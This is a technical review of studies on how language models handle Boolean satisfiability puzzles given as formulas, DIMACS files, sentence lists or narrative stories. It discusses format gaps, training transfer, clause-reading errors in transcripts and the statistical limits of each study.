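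Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's paired score rises from 0.10 on formulas to 0.23 on stories without any gain in reasoning. A model that ignores the puzzle and answers "satisfiable" with probability g gets both formulas of a pair right with probability g(1 − g), which is at most 0.25 and close to zero if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Qwen calls almost every formula satisfiable. Given stories, it answers "satisfiable" a little more than half the time, whether or not the puzzle is solvable, so its score rises only because its answers are less one-sided. In DualStory, where the friends have dislikes instead of wishes, it leans toward "unsatisfiable" and calls 85% of the solvable puzzles unsolvable.

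DeepSeek-V3-0324's lead on DualStory has the same cause. Its average accuracy across satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances is about 0.60 for both formulas and DualStory, but its errors are spread more evenly between the two types in DualStory, so it gets more pairs right. In contrast, o3-mini leads on Story because it gets more verdicts right overall. The 13-point rise on unsatisfiable instances would be notable on its own, but with so many comparisons, a few differences of that size can arise by chance.

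One-sided answers also make agreement between versions hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, converted formulas into vertex cover problems, which involve picking a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches a chosen point, and into problems about packing objects into a space. For most of their 12 models, the verdict on the formula matched the verdict on the converted problem in more than 80% of cases. This agreement may not reflect stable reasoning, because many of the models tended to call every formula satisfiable, and a model that always gives the same answer will match on every case. The cases where the two verdicts differed are more informative. In those cases, the verdict on the formula was more likely to be right than the one on vertex cover, while the verdicts on formulas and packing problems were equally likely to be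 right.

### Training on one format and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues tested whether practice on formulas also helps with stories, as it should if the models' trouble with stories were only a lack of skill at solving puzzles. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could solve few of the puzzles beforehand, and trained it with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle, a program checked them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, with two small bonuses for proper layout.

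The training puzzles had 3 to 8 variables. One copy of the model was trained to find solutions to formulas, another to find solutions to Story puzzles, and a third to do MaxSAT on formulas. The first copy got better at formulas, including larger ones than it had trained on. It hardly improved on Story puzzles or DIMACS files, even though a DIMACS file contains the same literals in the same order as the formula.

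The researchers then repeated the experiment with a model twice as large, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and ran each test eight times. They report these average accuracies, in per cent, but none for DIMACS:

| Training | Solutions, formula | Solutions, Story | MaxSAT, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Solutions, formula | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| Solutions, Story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
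| MaxSAT, formula | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |
| Solutions, formula and Story | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 |

The gain on formulas is large and extends to puzzles bigger than those used in training. Only 6 of the 14 test sizes, or 43% of the puzzles, were as small as the training puzzles. Even if the model solved all of these, it must also have solved about half of the larger ones to reach 70.8%.

Practice on MaxSAT also helped the model find solutions, far more than practice at finding solutions helped it with MaxSAT. This makes sense, because if a formula is satisfiable, any assignment that satisfies the most clauses satisfies all of them and is therefore a solution.

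Practice with formulas lowered accuracy on Story puzzles from 4.4% to 0.6%, or from about six puzzles in 140 to about one. That is worse than random guessing. Every puzzle in the witness task has at least one solution, so a random string of 0s and 1s is correct with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ for n variables, which averages about 1.8% over the sizes in the test. The model may often have given no usable answer, or it may have made a consistent mistake, such as writing 1 for chewy when the grader expects 1 for crunchy. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations.

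After training on formulas, the smaller model wrote long and faulty arguments about DIMACS files. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it relied too heavily on one style of reasoning to translate other formats into a usable form. They add that training concentrated on one notation may also partly explain why finished models' accuracy differs between formats.

That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It covers two small models from one family, one training algorithm and one story template. The appendix attributes the lack of carry-over to current training methods rather than model size, which is a lot to infer from models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

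The Story format was also hard to learn directly. Even the model trained on Story puzzles reached only 11.3% on them. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak starting point, and the arithmetic of GRPO supports that explanation. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, all 16 answers to a puzzle will be wrong about half the time, so comparing them doesn't show which was better. At 12.9%, the starting accuracy on formulas, this happens about one time in nine. The training puzzles were smaller than the test puzzles, so success rates during training were probably higher, but stories would still have given the model fewer successes to learn from.

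Training on both formats gave about the same Story accuracy as training on stories alone. The model trained on both could solve 64% of the formulas but could not use that ability on most of the stories. However, if the mixed run was as long as the others, it reached that accuracy with fewer stories, so the formulas may have helped a little.

The main results also support a more encouraging comparison, which the paper doesn't make. DeepSeek built the larger Distill model on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it on a broad range of reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The Distill model finds solutions to 83% of the formulas and the Instruct model to 15%. The difference is also large in the other formats: 62% against 6% for DIMACS, 50% against 8% for Story and 46% against 4% for DualStory. Broad training in reasoning therefore seems to help even with cookie stories,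 which the training text is unlikely to have included. It helps more with formulas, so the gap in percentage points between formulas and stories widens as the model improves.

Studies of training on different subjects have similarly mixed results. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on constraint puzzles alone and tested it on hard competition mathematics. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, a model reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic problems. Training on other puzzles helped moderately, and training on mathematics and science helped much less.

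Format may contribute to such results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training a model on logic puzzles in a fairly fixed layout improved its scores on Zebra puzzles, which are grids of clues about who owns what, but lowered its scores on Countdown, a game about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The researchers suspect the fixed layout caused the drop, though Countdown is also a different kind of problem. Unlike the experiment with formulas and cookies, none of these studies changes only the format while keeping the instances the same.

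### Newer models

All nine models in the comparison date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison of formulas, DIMACS files and stories for 2026 models, so it is unknown whether current models show gaps like those of QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. The stable scores of o3-mini across the three formats suggest that such gaps are not inevitable.

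The nearest substitute, *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026), uses a different kind of constraint, XOR, which requires two variables to be equal or to differ. Its puzzles describe 12 laboratories whose records may have had all their signs flipped by accident, so that increases look like decreases. Two laboratories that ran the same experiment should agree. If their records agree, either both are flipped or neither is, and if they disagree, exactly one is. Each comparison is therefore an XOR constraint. Every puzzle has 22 of these constraints and gives the status of two laboratories. No assignment meets all 24 conditions, and the model has to find the only one that meets 23.

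In the formal version the model receives the constraints as equations. In the prose version it reads 44 short laboratory reports and has to work out which two describe the same experiment. All six models did worse on the prose, even when the biology in it favoured neither of the leading answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, fell from 43 of 48 puzzles to 37, a difference that could be chance, and Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, fell from 46 to 38. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which solved all 48 formal puzzles but only 38 in prose. If the two versions were equally hard for it, the probability of such a one-sided split would be about 0.002 by the exact McNemar test.

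Unlike a cookie story, the prose version requires the model to infer the pairs, because the reports don't identify them. Zeevi and colleagues have some evidence that this step causes much of Claude Opus 5's difficulty. In a version whose reports favoured a wrong answer on biological grounds, the model solved only 21 of 48 puzzles when the prompt told it to put the evidence into formal terms. Adding a sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised this to 44, close to its score on the equations. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 without the sentence and 41 with it. So a capable model of 2026 can still fail many puzzles because of the surrounding text, but how many depends heavily on the model and on what the text leaves unstated.

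More formal wording isn't always better. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite mathematics, logic and programming problems without changing their answers. Some rewrites split a problem into steps, and others removed the story and made the wording more symbolic. They tested eight models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4. When GPT-4o chose a rewrite from the problem text alone, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points. When a rule chose the rewrite by problem type, accuracy rose by 11 points. The problems came from ordinary benchmarks, not from SAT instances checked by a solver, and only a language model and people checked that the versions were equivalent.

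In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept their puzzles in plain language and only replaced rules with equivalent ones, such as "if A, then B" with "not A, or B". Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, and the three models they tested, including OpenAI's o3, changed their answers on 21% to 38% of the puzzles. They changed far fewer answers when asked again with the same wording. Rewording alone can thus produce a gap as large as the one between formulas and stories for DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4.1, and those models might have had noticeably different Story scores with a second cookie template.

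## Lists of plain sentences compared with free narrative

Unlike a formula, a story is in English and often leaves readers to work out the conditions for themselves. A list of plain sentences is also in English, but each sentence states exactly one clause. Comparing lists with stories therefore removes the difference in language but keeps the difference in how explicitly the conditions are stated. When Es-sebbani and colleagues made this comparison, the models they tested did about equally well on six kinds of sentence list, but scored about 25 percentage points lower on stories written by a language model.

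### Puzzles that a computer solves without guessing

No clause in these puzzles has more than two literals, a restriction called 2-SAT. The chains of consequences that settled the five-clause dinner party work for all such puzzles. A program can treat every literal as a point and every clause as two arrows between points. It then groups the literals that lead to each other and checks whether any variable shares a group with its negation. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the puzzle. A clause with three literals gives no such arrows, because ruling out one literal still leaves a choice between the other two.

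In their slides for ICML, a machine learning conference held in July 2026, Es-sebbani and colleagues argue that failures on such easy puzzles reveal "a reasoning gap, not a search gap". The claim depends on defining search narrowly, as trial and error among many combinations. A model can read every clause correctly and still fail to find the solution because it loses track of a long chain of implications. Easy puzzles make such failures less likely but don't rule them out.

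The puzzles come in families, each with its own structure. These four provide the main results:

| Family | Structure | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle | A chain of rules leads from a variable to its negation, and another leads back | No |
| EquivalenceCore | A few variables are free, and each of the others must equal one of them or be its opposite | Yes |
| Backbone | Pairs of clauses such as "Ana or Ben comes" and "Ana comes or Ben stays away" force some values; the other clauses are all positive or all negative | Yes |
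| MonoBridge | One group of clauses asks for guests to come, another asks for guests to stay away, and a single clause links the groups | Yes |

On solvable puzzles, the accuracies below count only valid witnesses. On ImplicationCycle they count correct verdicts. The researchers used four models for their detailed experiments, and with sentence lists these models reached the following accuracies, in per cent:

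| Family and number of clauses | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle, 75 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 45.0 |
| EquivalenceCore, 20 | 21.7 | 38.3 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Backbone, 75 | 58.3 | 38.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| MonoBridge, 75 | 35.0 | 11.7 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The lists were hard at these sizes, and a model that fails on nearly every list can't score much lower on stories. The preprint covers seven models. The slides mention ten, but their results table includes only four of the original seven, with the same scores, so it adds no new information about formats.

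### Six templates and three genres

Es-sebbani and colleagues found similar accuracy across all six templates. The most abstract template produces "Either A is true or B is false (or both)", while the party version produces sentences like "Ana attends or Ben doesn't attend (or both)". If models had trouble with content about people and parties, they should have been less accurate on the party version.

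The team template is the only one that leaves out "(or both)", so it also provides an accidental test of how models read "or". If a model took "either Ana is on the Red team or Ben is on the Red team" to mean exactly one of them, the Backbone puzzles would have no solution, because the pair of clauses that forces Ana's value would require Ben to be both on Ana's team and on the opposite one. Accuracy on the team template was similar to accuracy on the other templates, so the models apparently read "either ... or" as "at least one" most of the time.

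These results seem to conflict with those for the cookie stories in *SATQuest*, which also come from a fixed template but greatly reduce several models' accuracy. However, the cookie stories require an answer in digits, while a model that reads about party guests can answer with their names and "attends" or "doesn't attend". The cookie clauses can also have more than two literals, and *SATQuest* compares the stories with mathematical notation, which the 2-SAT study doesn't include. Either of these could matter more than the template itself.

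For the narratives, a language model first wrote an introduction that presented the characters. It then wrote two or three sentences for each clause, conveying the rule through "detective reasoning, witness testimony, or evidence analysis". An invented example shows how indirect this can get. The clause is "the butler is innocent or the detective is the murderer":

> The housekeeper swore by the butler's alibi. "And if he lied to me," she told the detective, "you had better look for the knife in your own coat."

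A reader has to understand that a false alibi means the butler is guilty, that the knife in the coat means the detective is the murderer, and that "if he lied" links the two. A careless reader might instead take the first sentence as proof that the butler is innocent, and so treat half of the clause as a fact.

The prompt with the stories listed every character and the two possible descriptions, so the models didn't have to identify the variables. Their accuracy was still about 25 points lower than on the sentence lists. Detective stories were the hardest, followed by spy stories and then heist stories.

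### Whether parsing explains the drop

Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to distracting context and weaker cues to the structure, which make the clauses harder to extract. This is a reasonable reading because both versions use the same kind of logic and language, and changing the subject from doors to dinner guests made little difference. The biggest change was in how openly the text stated each clause. But narrative also changes other things, some of which could lower accuracy even if the model understood every clause.

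The comparison is less precise than it could be. The researchers compare lists and stories at similar numbers of clauses but don't report how often a model solved a formula as a list and failed on it as a story. Each setting has only ten formulas. If all wordings of a formula gave the same result and the lists and stories used separate formulas, the margin of error on one model's drop in one setting could reach 44 points. The drop is therefore convincing only as a pattern across many settings.

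#### Length

The story uses two or three sentences for each clause, so a list of 75 sentences becomes 150 to 225, plus the introduction. The extra text could make a model lose track of clauses it had interpreted correctly.

The experiment with irrelevant clauses suggests that a longer list can be harder even when every sentence in it is equally clear. The researchers added "filler" clauses about new characters, which can be satisfied without affecting the rest of the puzzle. Adding 25 of them to a list of 75 clauses significantly lowered accuracy on Backbone and MonoBridge, and adding 30 to a list of 20 did the same on EquivalenceCore. There was no significant effect on ImplicationCycle.

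However, difficulty depended on more than the amount of text. In EquivalenceCore, 20 real clauses with 30 fillers could be easier than 50 real clauses. The model outputs suggest that when models failed to merge the variables that must be equal, they kept rechecking the same equivalences, which took more effort than processing the fillers.

Filler clauses are also an imperfect substitute for narrative, because each one adds a condition to satisfy, while a sentence about fog on the docks adds none. Padding the list with descriptive sentences like that would be a better control.

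Long stories may also leave less room for the answer. The two Phi models had a limit of 16,384 tokens, half that of the other two, and reached it in 14.9% and 30.5% of cases. Qwen3-Next reached its limit in 1.3% of cases, and GPT-OSS never did. The published rates don't separate lists from stories, so the limit may have caused part of the drop, but probably not all of it. At the sizes in the table above, the four-model average would fall by less than 25 points even if both Phi models scored zero on every story. If the drop was as large at those sizes as elsewhere, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS must have lost accuracy too.

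#### Order

Clause order is an unlikely cause of the gap, because the writing model received the clauses one at a time and numbered its clues as it went. Shuffling a list did change accuracy, however, even though the sentences stayed the same and each was as easy to parse as before (p < 0.003 for three of the four families and p = 0.035 for ImplicationCycle).

Presentation can affect search directly. Most families were easier in the original order because it keeps related clauses together, but EquivalenceCore was easier after shuffling. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring clauses in those puzzles look like patterns that lead models to commit to a wrong structure too early. Moving only the linking clause in MonoBridge had no significant effect, perhaps because models often restate the whole puzzle before simplifying it.

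A related experiment shows that models gain little from patterns in a list. The researchers copied 50 Backbone clauses and changed the names in the copy, which doubled the puzzle's length without adding anything new to solve. The models rarely noticed the repetition, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that on 100 distinct clauses.

Narrative might interfere with search in the same way as shuffling. When "Ana attends or Ben doesn't attend" comes right before "Ben attends or Cleo doesn't attend" in a list, the connection through Ben is obvious. If a narrative spreads these statements across two paragraphs of testimony, a model could interpret both correctly and still miss the connection, which would lower its accuracy.

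#### Mistakes by the storyteller

Some stories may also express the wrong puzzle. The paragraph check described earlier covers the characters and the signs but not the "or" between them, so nobody knows how many clauses have the wrong connective.

A low error rate per clause could explain a large drop in accuracy from lists to stories. Suppose a model solves 70% of puzzles as lists and 45% as stories. If any misstated or misread clause ruins the answer, errors in about 36% of the stories would account for the drop. In a puzzle with 50 clauses, that takes an error rate of only about 0.9% per clause, because 0.991^50 is about 0.64. In practice some errors would be harmless, so the real rate could be higher. This rate covers both clauses the storyteller misstated and clauses the model misread, and accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

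#### Whether models can recover the clauses

The natural way to check whether the stories faithfully express the formula is to ask a model to write down the clauses before solving anything. Es-sebbani and colleagues state that models can recover the formula from the stories when explicitly asked, which would mean that the stories are faithful and the models just don't translate them unprompted. They cite the paper's section on puzzles made of renamed copies, but the paper reports no recovery test there or elsewhere.

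The closest existing test is the check during story writing, which covered one paragraph at a time. Recovering 50 or 75 complete clauses from a whole story is much harder. A proper test would compare the model's list with the original formula and then have the model solve both. If it did equally well on both, the story would have caused no lasting parsing errors, and the drop in accuracy would have to come from how the model works when it isn't asked for a list.

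#### Genre

The order of difficulty among the genres fits the parsing explanation. Detective stories tend to be more indirect than heist stories, and Es-sebbani and colleagues think the indirectness hides the logical form. They also found smaller differences between genres on ImplicationCycle, where each clause shares a literal with the next, and suggest that the shared literals make the stories more coherent.

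World knowledge could produce the same results. A model that expected a single murderer would wrongly reject solutions to some detective puzzles, but its accuracy would not suffer on ImplicationCycle, where "unsatisfiable" is the right answer, so genre differences would be smaller in that family too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing detective stories with innocuous facts, such as who took which train, or heist stories that are as indirect as the detective ones.

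### A story with a list of conditions

The puzzles in *SATBench*, by Wei and colleagues, fall between a list and a free narrative because they state the conditions separately from the opening scene. The prompt also instructs the model to treat only these as conditions. The model therefore doesn't have to find the conditions in a story, but it does have to understand each sentence.

Even so, accuracy falls steeply as the number of conditions grows. The hard puzzles have 31 to 50 clauses. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the 22 models that Wei and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier:

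| Model | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | Average over easy, medium and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 58.2 |

GPT-4o showed no ability to tell solvable hard puzzles from unsolvable ones. It recognised 81.1% of the solvable puzzles but was wrong about 81.1% of the unsolvable ones. If it always gave a verdict, it answered "satisfiable" equally often for both kinds, so its higher score on the solvable puzzles is not evidence of skill at them.

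Wei and colleagues identify three systematic errors, which are the bias towards "satisfiable", leaving out conditions, and handling the context inconsistently. It can be hard to tell from the verdict alone which error a model made, because a model that leaves out a condition will sometimes call an unsatisfiable puzzle satisfiable even if its guesses are unbiased.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of solvable puzzles, but the judging model found a valid assignment in its explanation for only 46.1%. Claude therefore gave many of its correct "satisfiable" answers without finding a solution. On unsolvable puzzles, the corresponding figures were 66.4% and 61.1%. For o4-mini, the gap on solvable puzzles was smaller, at 95.0% against 73.2%.

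Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because proving that there is no solution may require checking every assignment, while finding one solution is enough to prove a puzzle satisfiable. That fits the results for most models but not DeepSeek-R1, which did better on hard unsatisfiable puzzles than on hard satisfiable ones, more than a quarter of which it labeled unsatisfiable. On the cookie stories in *SATQuest*, however, it was much more accurate on satisfiable puzzles. Its tendency toward one answer or the other therefore seems to depend on the puzzles and their wording.

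None of these scores measures a format gap, because the tested models never receive the bare formula. Only the judge is given it, when checking an explanation. The project's code instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describe one way to run the test for verdicts on the puzzles and another for judging explanations, but neither replaces the story with its formula. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the difficulty of *SATBench* comes from the stories. Testing models on the formulas alone would be easy to add, since a formula already exists for every puzzle.

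### Rewriting brainteasers as competition problems

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, removing the story from existing puzzles. The researchers collected difficult brainteasers from the puzzle website Braingle and selected the 30 hardest mathematical ones that could be restated in the style of a mathematics competition. OpenAI's o3 rewrote them, and the researchers checked the rewrites. They then gave both versions to o3, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

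All three models solved more puzzles in the rewritten form, but the gains were small, and most puzzles had the same result in both versions. Han and colleagues call the improvement slight or modest and conclude that such rewriting doesn't reliably raise accuracy. Each of the 30 puzzles accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Even a model that still solved every puzzle it had solved before rewriting would need to solve at least six more for the exact McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05. Small gains by all three models suggest that rewriting may help, but the models attempted the same 30 puzzles, so a few fortunate rewrites could have helped all of them.

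Even a large gain would not have come purely from easier parsing, because models trained on competition problems are familiar with competition style, and a good rewriter may organise a puzzle in a way that already points towards its solution. The grader was also o3, which compared each answer with a human solution. Han and colleagues checked 20 of its judgements for each model's output and found no errors.

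The rewriting step is better evidence about parsing than the accuracy scores are. It is close to the recovery test missing from the 2-SAT study, because o3 had to extract the whole problem from a story before anyone solved it. It produced an equivalent problem in 24 of 30 cases and made small omissions in the other six, such as dropping a constraint, which the researchers corrected by hand. With so few puzzles, the true success rate could be from about 61% to 92%. These were the hardest puzzles in the set, but o3 did not have to solve them while rewriting them. A model that leaves something out of one story in five under those conditions will probably also make omissions when it has to read and solve a puzzle at the same time.

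## Why bare machine notation can be hard to read

A DIMACS file contains only a puzzle's conditions, without the surrounding text of a detective story, yet most models in *SATQuest* solved slightly fewer puzzles from these files than from formulas. The files are compact because they omit the "and" and "or" signs that connect the numbers, so a model has to supply those signs from memory for every row.

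### What a row leaves out

The first clause in one of the *SATQuest* files is the row "-2 -9 6 0", which means (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₉ ∨ x₆). The row has no ∨ between the literals and no x to show that the numbers name variables.

The remaining notation also has more familiar meanings. People usually take a list of requirements to mean "all of these", not "at least one". A minus sign in front of a 2 normally makes a negative number. The digits 0 and 1 are especially confusing because in the file 1 is the name of a variable and 0 ends a clause, but the models must answer with a string in which 1 means true and 0 means false.

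The prompt mentions that the formula is in DIMACS format but doesn't explain the minus sign or the 0. The prompt in *SATURN* (2025), a project that trains models on SAT puzzles, also uses a notation with no sign for "or", but it describes the rule and gives a solved example. There, "!A!BC" means "not A, or not B, or C". Adding a similar explanation to the DIMACS prompt would be an easy experiment. If accuracy rose to the level for formulas, the models had probably not learned the rules well enough. Otherwise, they had probably learned the rules but failed to apply them consistently.

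### Four transcripts of models reading DIMACS

An appendix to *SATQuest* prints extracts from four attempts, two by DeepSeek-R1 and two by QwQ-32B, to find solutions to puzzles with 9 or 10 variables. Each time the model worked directly on the rows of integers, and the extracts suggest that knowing the rules was not enough.

DeepSeek-R1 began one attempt by correctly stating that each clause needs at least one true literal. Later it decided that variable 6 was false and returned to the row "-2 -9 6 0". With 6 out of play, the row still requires -2 or -9, so variables 2 and 9 must not both be true. But the model wrote that the row "becomes -2 AND -9" and made both variables false. This table compares the two readings when variable 6 is false:

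| Variable 2 | Variable 9 | What the row means | DeepSeek-R1's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | allowed | allowed |
| false | true | allowed | ruled out |
| true | false | allowed | ruled out |
| true | true | ruled out | ruled out |

Checking this row again won't reveal the mistake, because any assignment that meets the stricter condition also satisfies the real clause. The mistake causes a conflict when another clause needs variable 2 or 9 to be true. Suppose the puzzle has only one solution with variable 6 false, and the three allowed combinations are equally likely to be part of it. The misreading would then rule out that solution two times out of three.

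DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake in its other transcript, where it took "-5 -1" to mean that both variables had to be false. QwQ-32B read "5 3 -4 9 0" as a list of four values, with 5, 3 and 9 true and 4 false. In the next row, "-1 -2 7 -6 0", it tentatively listed 7 as false although 7 has no minus sign. It then wrote that one true literal is enough and corrected itself.

The error in the last transcript is less obvious. QwQ-32B had already set variables 1 and 2 to false when it reached the clause "-1 -2 -4". A false variable makes its negative literal true, so the clause was already satisfied and variable 4 could be true or false. The model concluded that variable 4 had to be false. It may have confused false variables with false literals, which would leave -4 as the only way to satisfy the clause, or it may again have read "or" as "and".

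GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 sometimes rewrote the rows in logical symbols first. This could well help, because the ∨ between two literals is then written out when the model returns to the clause. But the appendix has no transcript of a model doing this, and the *SATQuest* preprint also offers another explanation for these two models' steadier scores, which is that their shorter answers leave fewer opportunities for error.

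The transcripts are individual examples, not a controlled test, so they show that the errors occur but not how often. The appendix doesn't report whether the four final answers were wrong, and it doesn't include the same models' work on formulas, where they might make similar mistakes. A controlled test would run one model on the same files with and without an instruction to rewrite the clauses.

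Negation itself may not be the problem. Es-sebbani and colleagues presented puzzles as lists of sentences, and one family of puzzles contained a block of clauses that were either all positive or all negative. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p > 0.9), and the models handled negation without trouble in the reasoning that the researchers inspected. This is only a hint that models keep track of "doesn't attend" more easily than a minus sign, because the models and puzzles were different.

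### Numbers, tokens and names

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may not match the units that matter for the task. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reviews evidence that tokenisers can split integers at arbitrary places, that grouping digits differently changes accuracy in arithmetic, and that a change in spacing can alter a model's behaviour. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, found that models reason less well when tokens merge or obscure the basic units of a problem. With a format that kept the units separate, the small model GPT-4o-mini could outperform the larger o1 on structured reasoning.

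These studies don't test DIMACS, and tokenisation doesn't obviously explain the errors in the transcripts. Spaces already separate the literals, and no variable in the *SATQuest* test set has a number above 16. A tokeniser is more likely to split numbers in files from industry, which may have hundreds of thousands of variables. With the letters in *SATURN*, it could instead merge "BC" into one token, although "BC" contains two literals.

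The choice of names should not matter either. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) defines two texts as alpha-equivalent if consistently renaming interchangeable symbols turns one into the other. *LGMT* (2026) uses this idea to test models by renaming the objects and relations in a logic problem and checking whether the model reaches the same judgement about what follows.

Variables are easier to rename safely in DIMACS than in prose. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used a program to rename a variable from "a" to "coefalpha", and the program also changed the English article, producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". This mistake can't happen in the clauses of a DIMACS file, because every integer there except 0 refers to a variable.

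### Renumbering the pigeonhole puzzle

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested the effect of renumbering on the pigeonhole puzzle, a famous unsatisfiable problem. Every pigeon needs its own hole, and there is one more pigeon than there are holes. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but the formula does not state how many pigeons or holes there are. It has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a clause for each pigeon requiring it to have a hole, and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons preventing the two from sharing that hole.

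With four pigeons and three holes, this takes 12 variables and 22 clauses. If variables 1 to 3 put the first pigeon in each of the three holes, 4 to 6 do the same for the second pigeon, and so on, the file has a regular layout. Renumbering the variables and shuffling the literals in each clause destroys the pattern, as in this invented example:

| Meaning | Regular layout | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
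| The first pigeon has a hole | 1 2 3 0 | 12 4 7 0 |
| The second pigeon has a hole | 4 5 6 0 | 9 2 11 0 |
| The first and second don't share hole 1 | -1 -4 0 | -2 -7 0 |
| The first and third don't share hole 1 | -1 -7 0 | -7 -5 0 |

The clauses also appear in a random order. None of this changes the logic, because renaming the variables turns any solution of one version into a solution of the other. The same holds for any step in a proof that there is no solution.

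Verma used five sizes, from three to seven holes, and made 15 scrambled versions of each. Llama 3.3 gave the right verdict on all five regular files but on only 5 of the 75 scrambled ones (6.7%). Its accuracy fell by at least 86.7 points at every size. The drop is far larger than any format gap in *SATQuest*, even though the regular and scrambled files are both in DIMACS format.

Five formulas are too few to reach the usual significance threshold if one counts only the direction of each change, since even five drops out of five give a p-value of 0.0625. Comparing all 16 versions of each formula is more informative. If the layout made no difference, the regular file would be no more likely than the other 15 to be among the few that the model got right. It was among them at all five sizes, which would happen by chance roughly once in 50,000 times. The effect on Llama 3.3 is therefore very unlikely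 to be chance, but it may not extend to other models or puzzles.

Llama 4 showed no such drop because it was already wrong on all five regular files. It was right on 5 of the 75 scrambled files, and those 5 all had three holes. Llama 3.3 had the same 6.7% accuracy on the scrambled files, so the two models' accuracy differed only on the regular layout.

Llama 3.3 was strongly biased towards "satisfiable" in the tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, and its 93% error rate on the scrambled files fits that bias. The unusual result is therefore its perfect score on the regular files, where something about the layout made it answer "unsatisfiable" instead. It may have recognised the layout of a textbook example and remembered the answer. Or it may have reasoned about the clauses, and the consecutive numbers made it easier to see which ones belonged to the same pigeon.

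Verma tested whether the models recognise the layout of the pigeonhole puzzle and recall its verdict, "unsatisfiable". Verma gave them 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble the puzzle and 48 random satisfiable formulas with the same number of variables and a similar ratio of clauses to variables. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 9 of the lookalikes unsatisfiable but only 1 of the random formulas. For Llama 4 the difference was only one formula. The resemblance seems to push Llama 3.3 towards "unsatisfiable", but if it had relied only on recall, it should have been wrong about most of the lookalikes.

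The experiment also can't isolate the effect of renumbering, because it reorders clauses and literals at the same time. Clause order alone affected accuracy on the sentence lists of Es-sebbani and colleagues, so reordering might explain part of the drop. Versions that change only the numbers or only the order would help separate the two effects. Random formulas like those in *SATQuest* are safer than famous ones for comparing formats, because they have no familiar layout that could raise the score on one format.

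Models trained for formal work can also depend on a particular wording. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) studied models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They made 5 to 15 versions of each of 488 mathematical problems, with computer-checked evidence that the versions were equivalent. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 78.4% of the original statements in the validation set and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. In the test set, the rate fell only from 61.7% to 59.7%.

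Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model. Olejniczak and colleagues interpret the larger drop on these problems as a sign that the model depends on the forms of the problems used to select it. The rewrites included changes to the algebra as well as to names, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of renaming alone.

To address this, they gave the model several versions of the same problem. When they spread the eight attempts over eight rewrites, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 77.2% of the validation problems and 64.0% of the test problems, more than it solved from the original test statements. This works because Lean rejects faulty proofs, so one success in eight is enough. The same method could work for satisfiable SAT puzzles. A program would renumber the variables in the file in several ways, translate each answer back to the original numbers, and keep any assignment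 that satisfies every clause.

### Solver difficulty and model accuracy

The main experiment in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* tests whether puzzles that take a solver longer are also harder for language models. Each model received the same 243 instances as DIMACS files.

The central comparison uses Tseitin formulas, which are puzzles about a network of points joined by lines. Each line is on or off. At some points the number of lines that are on must be odd, and at the others it must be even. Adding up these numbers across all the points counts each line that is on twice, so the total is always even. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the rules can't all hold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this contradiction involves the whole network, which makes it hard for both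 solvers and language models to find.

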